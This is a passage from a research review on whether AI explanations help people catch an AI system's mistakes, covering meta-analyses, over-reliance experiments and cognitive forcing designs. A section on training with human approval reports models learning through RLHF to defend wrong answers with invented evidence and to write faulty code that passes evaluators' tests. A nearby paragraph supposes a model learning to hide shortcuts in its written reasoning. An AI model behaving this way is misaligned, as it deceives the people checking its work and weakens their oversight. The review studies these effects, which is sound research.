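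The ranking of explanation types also changed between versions of the analysis, which is another reason for caution. The earlier version, Haag's (2024) *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled 14 articles and found effects of 0.18 for similar examples, 0.17 for counterfactual explanations and 0.06 for feature attributions. Feature attributions came first in the next version, after more studies had been added. The overall effect of explanations was 0.09 in both versions.

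Individual experiments sometimes find that one kind of explanation works best. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people predicted incomes and matched short biographies to occupations. They achieved complementary performance across the tasks when shown similar examples, but not when shown feature attributions. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also favoured examples. Yet *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reports that feature attributions, examples and the two together all failed to improve any measure of reliance compared with unexplained advice. Which kind works best seems to depend on the task and on how well the researchers built each version.

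### Why other meta-analyses have different headlines

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the AI system's answers. Their estimate was 0.07, almost the same as Haag's 0.09, but they had only nine articles and 11 comparisons between explained and plain answers, so their interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's estimate was significant because he had 68 comparisons.

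The two analyses also defined "explanation" differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence rating as an explanation, whereas Haag counted it as part of plain AI support. In the meal experiment, Schemmer and colleagues pooled the ingredient lists with the similar meals, while Haag used only the similar meals.

Schemmer and colleagues also found that explained AI support helped people far more with text (0.72) than with tables of data (0.01). Both figures compare people who had this support with people working alone, so the difference may reflect the quality of the AI systems' answers. The figure for tables came from only two articles, and both included the difficult task of predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

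Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems, with or without explanations. They mainly compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, rather than comparing AI systems with and without explanations. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone by 0.64.

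All these findings can be true of the same experiment, because they depend on the comparison. Suppose people judge 65% of cases correctly alone, 69% with an AI system's answers and 70% with answers and explanations, while the system alone gets 73%. Providing answers with explanations could then be called a success compared with no help (5 points better), a negligible improvement over providing only answers (1 point better) or a failure compared with the system alone (3 points worse).

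Whether the combination does better or worse than the better of the two alone depends mainly on who is better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which people did several tasks through the same interface. With bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

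They found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, and suggested that researchers give the subject less attention. But this is a weaker test than Haag's, which compared groups within the same experiment. Experiments with and without explanations also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these differences could hide a small benefit.

The team has since built a version that updates itself, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier work. The overall picture is much the same:

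| Meta-analysis | Articles | Compared with people alone | Compared with people who have plain AI answers | Compared with the better of person and AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.07 | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | 0.64 | – | −0.23 |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 | 0.09 | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 | 0.53 | – | −0.35 |

Unlike its predecessor, the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI in experiments where the system gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). That gain is measured against people working alone, so the result does not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the answers that came with them. The team also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and it treats the finding as a hypothesis for controlled experiments.

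### Does outcome feedback make the difference?

Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 articles in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded the conditions participants worked under. Typically, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies told people the right answers during the main task, and those ten supplied 98 of the 370 results.

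Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful. Someone who sees the right answer after each case can learn how often the AI system is wrong and how often she is. If she also sees explanations, she may notice that certain reasons tend to accompany wrong answers, and use this on later cases. Without feedback, she couldn't tell persuasive reasons for wrong answers from persuasive reasons for right ones.

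Berger and colleagues tested the idea with a Bayesian meta-regression, a model that estimates how the size of an effect varies with features of the studies. The model has three levels because results from the same experiment tend to resemble each other, as do experiments from the same study. The team fitted many versions of the model, with and without an effect of feedback and with and without publication bias, and averaged them, giving more weight to those that accounted better for the data. A Bayes factor of 21, for example, means that the data are 21 times as probable under the versions in which feedback matters as under those in which it does not.

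The outcome they analysed was complementary performance, measured against the better of person and AI alone:

| Studies | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback | Bayes factor for a difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 2.36 |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 21 |

Across all studies, the evidence that feedback matters was weak. It was much stronger among results with explanations, where the estimated difference was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Among results without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which is slight evidence against a difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI system is.

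These figures cannot establish that feedback caused the improvement. None of the 74 studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to, so the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons, such as easier tasks. The team repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one other feature of the studies, and the effects stayed in the same direction. But these checks cannot rule out that several features together explain the improvement, or that an unrecorded one does.

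The most striking cell in the table also rests on little evidence. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the supplement by Berger and colleagues lists explanations in just four of the ten studies. Two of those four directly compared support with and without explanations. In the reoffending experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, explained predictions led to no better judgements than plain ones. Bansal and colleagues used book and beer reviews and law school admission questions, and found no improvement from explanations over confidence ratings. If feedback were enough to make explanations useful, these two studies should have found a benefit.

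Experiments that randomly vary both explanations and feedback would provide stronger evidence. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), by Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, reports two. They measured how far people moved from their initial prediction towards the AI system's. Feedback clearly increased this movement in both experiments, while explanations had a modest effect that depended on how the team calculated the movement. Such movement is a sign of trust, but it improves a judgement only if the system's prediction is better than the person's.

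Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from feedback when it is prompt and accurate, and poorly when it is late or noisy. Someone who labels images can learn the right answer in seconds, but a judge who grants bail may wait months to learn the outcome, and one who denies it never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

### What a small average can hide

An average of 0.09 could mean that explanations help a little everywhere, or that they help a lot in some places and do harm in others. The statistic *I*² estimates how much of the variation between results is real, rather than due to the chance variation that comes from testing a limited number of people. *I*² was 50% in Haag's comparison of explained and plain answers, and 97.7% for complementary performance in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which mixed many more tasks and kinds of support.

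Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so on their evidence a new explanation could plausibly do substantial harm or substantial good. Haag's larger collection suggests less variation. When he removed the five of its 68 results that differed most from the rest, *I*² fell from 50% to 15% and the average hardly changed. Removing the most unusual results is bound to make the rest look more alike, but a fall this large suggests that all but a handful of the studies found similar, small effects.

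Effects can also cancel out within a single study, where *I*² cannot detect them. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If these effects stay constant, the average effect depends on how often the advice is wrong. Explanations add 0.8 × 4.3 − 0.2 × 4.6 = 2.5 points if the advice is right 80% of the time, but almost nothing if it is right 52% of the time.

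Researchers often choose how many wrong answers to include, so they partly determine the average they report. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar case, in which explanations written by a language model led people to follow the AI system more, largely when it was wrong, but did not change their overall accuracy. Haag could not check how common this is because too few of his studies reported the information he needed to analyse their AI systems' accuracy.

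Haag draws on cognitive fit theory to account for why explanations help in some settings and not in others. The information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed the theory in 1991 to make sense of conflicting experiments on graphs and tables. According to the theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the information in front of them. They can use a display directly if it suits the task, but otherwise they have to translate it in their heads, which takes effort and causes mistakes. For example, a table suits someone who needs one exact figure, while a graph suits someone looking for a trend.

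The same reasoning applies to explanations. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what to change, such as their salary, which helps them plan a new application. But a bank clerk who must decide quickly whether the applicant will repay has to work out what the hypothetical salary implies about the real one. Haag cites a study of medical images in which explanations of why the model gave its answer took less mental effort, and were associated with better performance, than explanations that required people to consider broader or hypothetical information. If the best kind of explanation depends on the task, an average over many tasks would show little difference between the kinds, as Haag's did.

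The theory is plausible, but the meta-analysis does not test it, because Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task. If one kind of explanation had clearly done better, that could have been attributed to good fit just as easily. In a proper test, independent raters would score the fit of each explanation before seeing the results, and the analysis would check whether those scores predict which studies found a benefit. The test would also have to account for how little most of the results vary once the five outliers are removed. Given that similarity, fit could matter much only if nearly all the explanations tested suited their tasks about equally well, or equally badly.

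## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong decisions?

In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations made medical students less accurate when the AI's advice was wrong. This is surprising, because seeing the reasons for an answer gives people more opportunity to spot a mistake.

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can operate in the same case. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or they may feel that checking the explanation isn't worth the effort. The explanation may have little bearing on whether the answer is right, or it may inaccurately describe how the model reached the answer. Training on human approval may also have made the answer and its explanation more convincing without making them more accurate. These causes need different remedies, since a more faithful explanation, for example, doesn't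 help someone who never reads it.

### Reasons as a sign of competence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, wanted a setting in which accepting every answer from an AI system would be a poor strategy. Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The team chose items on which the system was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Some participants saw the system's answer with a confidence figure. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases in the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

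People were right on the beer reviews 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% when the system also highlighted the words behind its answer. But on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the system's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

People may have accepted wrong answers to the logic questions because the arguments for them were as polished as those for right answers. One of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, in the same tone and at the same length. Few people seem to have tested these arguments. Of the comments the team analysed from people who saw explanations, only about 5% mentioned using the explanations to check the system's reasoning.

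However, people may have accepted wrong answers because they found the arguments persuasive, and not simply because they were given an argument. Explanations without useful content can help separate these possibilities. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested such explanations with 1,058 people, who guessed strangers' ages from photographs. Most also saw a model's guess, and some saw a heat map of the pixels that had supposedly influenced it. The genuine maps came from the model itself and concentrated on areas such as the eyes. Other maps came from a second model trained to rely partly on the background, and a third set highlighted random patches near the edge of the picture.

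| What people saw | Average error in years |
| --- | --- |
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and genuine map | 8.0 |
| Guess and map from the second model | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |

The model's guess helped, but none of the maps significantly changed people's accuracy or how closely they followed the model. People rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the genuine maps. One participant wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but followed its guesses because the ages sounded mostly correct.

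People therefore seem to have paid little attention to what the maps showed, as the competence account predicts. But the account also predicts that people will follow the model more closely when a map is added, and the experiment found no clear evidence of this. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a year or more, so it might have missed a smaller effect.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues proposed that, besides affecting trust, explanations make people hold the AI system more responsible for the result, which gives them less reason to be careful. They had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars would sell for more than $15,000. About half the participants saw feature attributions with the system's answers. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the system was right only half the time.

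Participants who found the system more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. In the team's statistical model, perceived transparency had an indirect association of 0.43 with these harmful switches through the two beliefs combined. Its direct association with them was −0.26, perhaps because understanding the system helped people catch its errors. The net association was 0.17.

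These figures are weak evidence that explanations caused the harm, because the researchers randomly assigned only whether people saw explanations. Someone who generally likes technology might rate a system as transparent, competent and responsible, and also follow its bad advice. Being assigned to see explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with the number of harmful switches, and with 200 people, a correlation below about 0.14 could easily be due to chance.

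*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found a similar association among 136 people who judged a system's answers to questions about short texts. Those who trusted the system more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, performed worse. The explanations from one automatic method received the lowest ratings, but the people who saw them scored highest. However, the differences in score between the groups were not significant. The system was right half the time, so distrust was more useful than it would be with a reliable system.

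An explanation's content can also matter because it agrees with what the evaluator already believes. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* by Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), counsellors at a European employment agency assessed people's risk of long-term unemployment after seeing an algorithm's rating. Only at three of the six job centres did they also see the six features that had most influenced the rating. These explanations made counsellors relatively more confident in their final assessments when they listed features that counsellors generally treated as strong causes of unemployment. The study measured confidence, not mistakes, and six job centres are few for a randomised comparison. But if people find familiar reasons reassuring, a wrong answer with a conventional justification will be especially hard to catch.

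### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers partly because they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. For example, suppose the system is right with probability *p*, and someone who checks its answer ends up right with probability *q*. If a right answer is worth *r* and checking takes effort worth *c*, checking is worthwhile when (*q* − *p*) × *r* > *c*. An explanation that doesn't lower *c* gives people no new reason to check.

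The team tested this account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw a highlighted path to the exit it recommended. When the recommendation was wrong, this path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the error. The researchers counted every acceptance of a wrong recommendation as over-reliance. They did not subtract the mistakes people would have made alone, but their comparisons between groups are still informative.

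Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance in either, but reduced it in hard mazes (50 by 50), where working out the route alone takes much longer. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too.

The researchers then replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The directions described the same route, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In both medium and hard mazes, people accepted more wrong exits with written directions than with highlighted paths. The directions were no better than having no explanation.

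Another study varied the benefit of checking rather than the effort it takes, by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they got right. If checking always reveals the right exit, it raises the chance of being right from 80% to 100%, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the higher one. As the account predicts, people accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate.

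The last study measured how much the explanations were worth to people. Participants repeatedly chose whether to solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for a smaller reward. The computer adjusted the smaller reward after each choice to estimate how much participants would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

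The results with written directions are also evidence against the competence account. If simply having an explanation made people trust the system, they would have accepted more wrong exits with directions than without them, and they did not. However, the researchers had deliberately removed features that might encourage trust. They called the system "the AI", described its answers as suggestions and did not state its accuracy. An explanation might impress people more in a polished commercial product.

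Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the effort of checking could also explain why explanations failed to help in earlier studies. The reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study may have been easy enough to judge without help, and the arguments in their logic questions may have been too hard to assess. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people given a list of ingredients still had to estimate the fat content of each one. This account is plausible, but the team proposed it after the results were known. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers set in advance how much effort checking would take.

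### Reasons that do not settle the answer

A person can understand an explanation in seconds and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Suppose a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists his age and previous arrests as the main reasons. A judge can confirm both facts from the file, but many people with the same record never reoffend, so the facts do not show whether this prediction is right. By contrast, if a program states that 8,633 is not a prime number because 89 × 97 = 8,633, a person can confirm the answer with one multiplication, even though finding those factors by hand takes many attempts.

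Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to the certificates that computer scientists use for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One such problem is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take exponentially longer as the network grows, but checking one only requires looking once at each connection. In tasks like this, a person can check an answer that a machine has found.

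Small changes to a task can remove this advantage. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. A path drawn to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that the others are further away. They predict that showing this path alone would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would.

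They also sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from published experiments, according to whether the explanation let people verify the answer:

| Could people verify the answer? | Combinations | Complementary performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 24 | 3, all of which may have owed nothing to the explanations |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results had appeared, and they had a theory to support. Two of the five successes also involved interactive explanations, which may have helped for reasons other than being easy to check. A more convincing test would have independent raters who haven't seen the results judge how easy each explanation is to check.

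The written directions in the maze experiment show that people may not check an answer even when they can check it fully. Fok and Weld's theory allows for this because it treats verifiability as a matter of degree, so an explanation helps to the extent that it reduces the effort of verification. Their theory and the cost-benefit account therefore make much the same predictions about mazes.

The two accounts differ more when people cannot establish the answer by checking. Paying people more to predict reoffending might make them study each case more carefully, but they still could not use the listed reasons to identify which predictions are wrong. If higher pay reduced over-reliance in maze tasks but not in tasks with risk scores, that would suggest lack of effort was only part of the problem.

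### Explanations that misreport the model

An explanation may also be unfaithful to the model. Someone who studies it carefully may then come to understand the model less well while feeling that they understand it better. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be before people can learn from it.

Researchers asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort wavy line charts into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, but the rest of the line had similar random bumps. A heat map marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. For some groups, the researchers shifted the marked area sideways so that it only partly overlapped the correct stretch. Participants practised on 20 charts, with the AI's answer revealed each time, and then predicted its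 answers on 20 more.

| Share of the marked area in the right place | AI's answers predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. The drop in scores between the 100% and 85% maps could be due to chance, but people did clearly worse with the 70% maps than with either of the more accurate kinds. Making the maps less accurate still had little effect, because scores were already close to 50%. Individuals also differed widely. With fully accurate maps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others were near chance. With the two least accurate kinds, nobody got more than 15 right.

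People's sense of understanding fell less sharply than their performance. With fully accurate maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% with the 70% accurate maps and 37% with the 55% accurate maps, although hardly anyone using these maps could predict the AI's answers well. Someone with this false sense of understanding may be less suspicious of a wrong answer.

But the experiment did not test that possibility. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so there were no wrong decisions to accept, and every group saw some kind of explanation. The age-guessing experiment is closer to a direct test. The maps from its second model were unfaithful because that model had not produced the guesses, but they had no detectable effect on accuracy or trust.

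Baer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds less accurately when the AI's explanations were incorrect or misleading. But those explanations were wrong about the birds in the pictures, not just about how the model worked. People who believe a false statement about the case can be led directly to the wrong answer, whereas a false account of the model matters only if they use it to decide whether to trust the model.

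Training could also make a language model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. An evaluator who read the reasoning to find shortcuts would then miss more of them, and might wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour had improved.

### Training on human approval

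Training can affect both the answers people judge and the reasoning behind them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards whatever raters approve of, so a model can improve its score by making its mistakes more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave an early demonstration of this with small models of about seven billion parameters. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One version of this model learned from people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and another from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. A separate model wrote computer programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward was a substitute for human approval, chosen because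 people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. Each person had three minutes for an answer or ten minutes for a program, and did not know whether it was produced before or after the training.

| Training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
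| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings of answers and arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved in either case. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and acceptance of wrong programs by 18.3 points. To keep the comparison fair, the team measured acceptance only on problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

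After training, the first model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and arguments that contained subtle causal errors. The programming model produced faulty programs that were harder to read but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The researchers had not told either model to mislead anyone. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a sabotaged model did no better than chance here.

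These results do not isolate the effect of explanations. Every evaluator of the passages saw an argument with the answer, so the results compare arguments from before and after training. Evaluators of the programs saw no arguments. Three minutes is also too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (units of text about the size of a short word) very carefully, and with more time, evaluators might have caught many of the errors. Training on approval may therefore do the most harm on tasks that already take a long time to check.

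### When explanations reduced over-reliance

The clearest exceptions come from mazes where the system's errors were easy to see. In a small follow-up study, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong exit. Another 16 people, who saw a path that stopped at the wall, accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw no path. Both results support the cost-benefit account, because the displays made checking almost effortless.

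The blue path is also an unrealistically good explanation. To change its colour at the right point, a system must detect that the path has crossed a wall, so it could reject the path before recommending the exit. Ordinary explanations come from systems that have not detected their mistakes. The plain highlighted path is more realistic because people had to find the crossing themselves, and it still reduced over-reliance in hard mazes.

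The successes that Fok and Weld list include trivia and other factual questions, where a person could compare the answer with the supporting text. This fits their view that people need evidence to verify the answer. But complementary performance measures total accuracy, which can also rise when an explanation persuades people to accept more right answers, so these successes do not necessarily mean that people accepted fewer wrong ones.

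The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study are a different kind of exception. When the system was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest this happened because most people could recognise the system's mistakes on these reviews without help. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they could soon see that the system made obvious errors. One reported following its advice for a few rounds, then giving up after two wrong answers. In a sample of comments, 30% of those about book reviews described mostly ignoring the system, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for logic questions.

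If this interpretation is right, explanations can make a system look competent only until people see enough evidence that it isn't. This would also help explain why Berger and colleagues found better results in studies that combined explanations with outcome feedback. However, participants received the same feedback on the beer reviews, where explanations made them less accurate when the system was wrong. Feedback may help only when the system's mistakes are obvious enough for people to learn to recognize them.

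None of these exceptions involved a system trained to get approval from the people checking it. Such training could weaken even easy and reliable checks, as Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests. The evaluators could run their own tests, normally a good way to find errors, but the model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

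## Which ways of presenting an explanation support independent judgement?

An evaluator who sees an answer and an explanation together can accept the answer and skip the explanation. Designers have tried to prevent this by making people think about a case before they see the AI system's answer, by showing evidence for and against each option instead of an answer, or by adapting the explanation to the reader.

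### Thinking before the advice arrives

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think as they decide. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. People who see an AI system's answer first may anchor on it. If they form their own view first, they can compare it with the system's answer, and a disagreement gives them a reason to read the explanation.

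Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them by listing the ingredients it had recognised and estimating how each replacement would change the carbohydrate and flavour. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so a careful participant could notice that an ingredient in the photograph was missing from its list.

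Some participants saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, and others worked without AI. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the suggestions and explanations stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- **Update:** the person chose alone, then saw the AI's suggestions and explanations and could change the choice.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestions and explanations appeared.

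The researchers analysed the three designs first as one group and then separately, and found no significant differences between them. The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

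When the AI was wrong, people made mistakes 51% of the time without its help, 92% with immediate explanations and 73% with forcing. Forcing therefore removed nearly half of the extra mistakes that came with the AI's help, but people still did much better on these meals without the AI.

Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point improvement on those should have raised the total by about 5 points. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have replaced one kind of error with another, so it is worthwhile only where missing an AI error does more harm than rejecting a good suggestion.

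People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations. They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, but these two differences could be due to chance. Buçinca made a stronger claim in the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, saying that participants disliked the forcing designs. Higher trust and liking were associated with lower accuracy when the AI was wrong.

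### Who benefits from forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split participants into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who correctly chose both the ingredient and its replacement from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. High scorers already did better on the task overall, so the researchers worry that forcing could widen the gap.

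The difference between the groups was smaller for the easier part of the task, finding the main source of carbohydrate, where forcing helped high scorers by 21 points and low scorers by 17. The high scorers gained more, but they were also the only group that trusted and liked the forcing designs reliably less than the immediate explanations.

Later studies disagree about how much need for cognition matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. But Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no difference in accuracy or mental effort between high and low scorers who judged loan applications.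 They suggest that the trait may matter less in more complex tasks. Their study used no forcing, so it does not show whether the two groups would have responded to it differently.

Forcing has other drawbacks besides effort. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI system's advice were less likely to use it, even though the system was more accurate. Cau and Spano cite the opposite concern, that people who revise an initial judgement may simply move towards the AI's answer, even when it is wrong. Any improvement in accuracy would then be due more to the quality of the advice than to independent thought.

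### What people have to think about

A delay gives people time to think but doesn't tell them what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared more specific prompts in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review drafts that an AI system had written, such as a document based on a long set of product reviews. The system also showed its plan, a list of the steps it proposed to take. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan. A second group had to say how the result would change if the system altered an important step. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

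The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions had no clear benefit and may have been worse than asking one. Perhaps looking for assumptions points people directly to places where the plan may have misunderstood the task, whereas imagining a changed step draws their attention to a plan the system did not follow.

Designers can also make people think by giving only part of an explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People accepted the fewest wrong suggestions with full explanations, more with partial explanations and the most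 with none.

This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance by making wrong answers easier to spot. If an explanation already makes checking easy, hiding part of it removes useful help. Forcing is more promising where people could find the error themselves but would not otherwise look for it, as with an ingredient missing from the AI's list.

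### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he called evaluative AI. His system would point out the most likely options, such as two possible diseases, rather than recommend one. The decision-maker would choose which options to explore and in what order, and the system would provide evidence for and against each one on request.

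Miller based this on research into decision-making, which found that people often narrow the options by intuition and then look for reasons for and against those that remain. A recommendation interrupts this process by directing attention to one option, so people tend to accept it or dismiss it. An evaluative system is meant to help them test their own ideas. Miller intended it for decisions that are infrequent and fairly important, since comparing options takes effort.

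Le and colleagues built such a system to help people decide whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It calculated the weight of evidence that each feature *x* of the house provided for an option *h*:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

For example, suppose that 30% of low-priced houses are very old, compared with 10% of other houses. Great age then gives "low" a weight of evidence of log(0.30/0.10) = log 3, or about 1.1. A positive weight supports the option, a negative weight counts against it, and zero does neither. If the three price categories are equally common, the odds of "low" start at 1 to 2. A weight of log 3 multiplies them by 3, giving 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. The system assumes that the features are independent, so it can add up their weights.

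People can disagree with the system about what matters. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor examining an image of skin for cancer. The model may give a large weight to dense hair in the image, but the doctor knows that hair is irrelevant and can ignore it.

In one case from the experiment, the screen showed a house's age, location, quality of construction, kitchen quality, fireplaces and air conditioning. For each price, bars showed how strongly each feature counted for or against it. "High" looked unlikely. "Low" had strong evidence both for and against it, and the house's age counted clearly against it. Most of the evidence about "medium" was weak. One participant chose "medium" because of the age. Another found "low" and "medium" about equally plausible and preferred "medium" because its evidence was more balanced. The display made them aware of an uncertainty that a single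 recommended price would have hidden.

For another house, all the evidence favoured "medium", and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Leaving out the recommendation made little difference here because the evidence came from the same model that would have made the recommendation, and all of it supported the same answer.

### Two tests of evaluative AI

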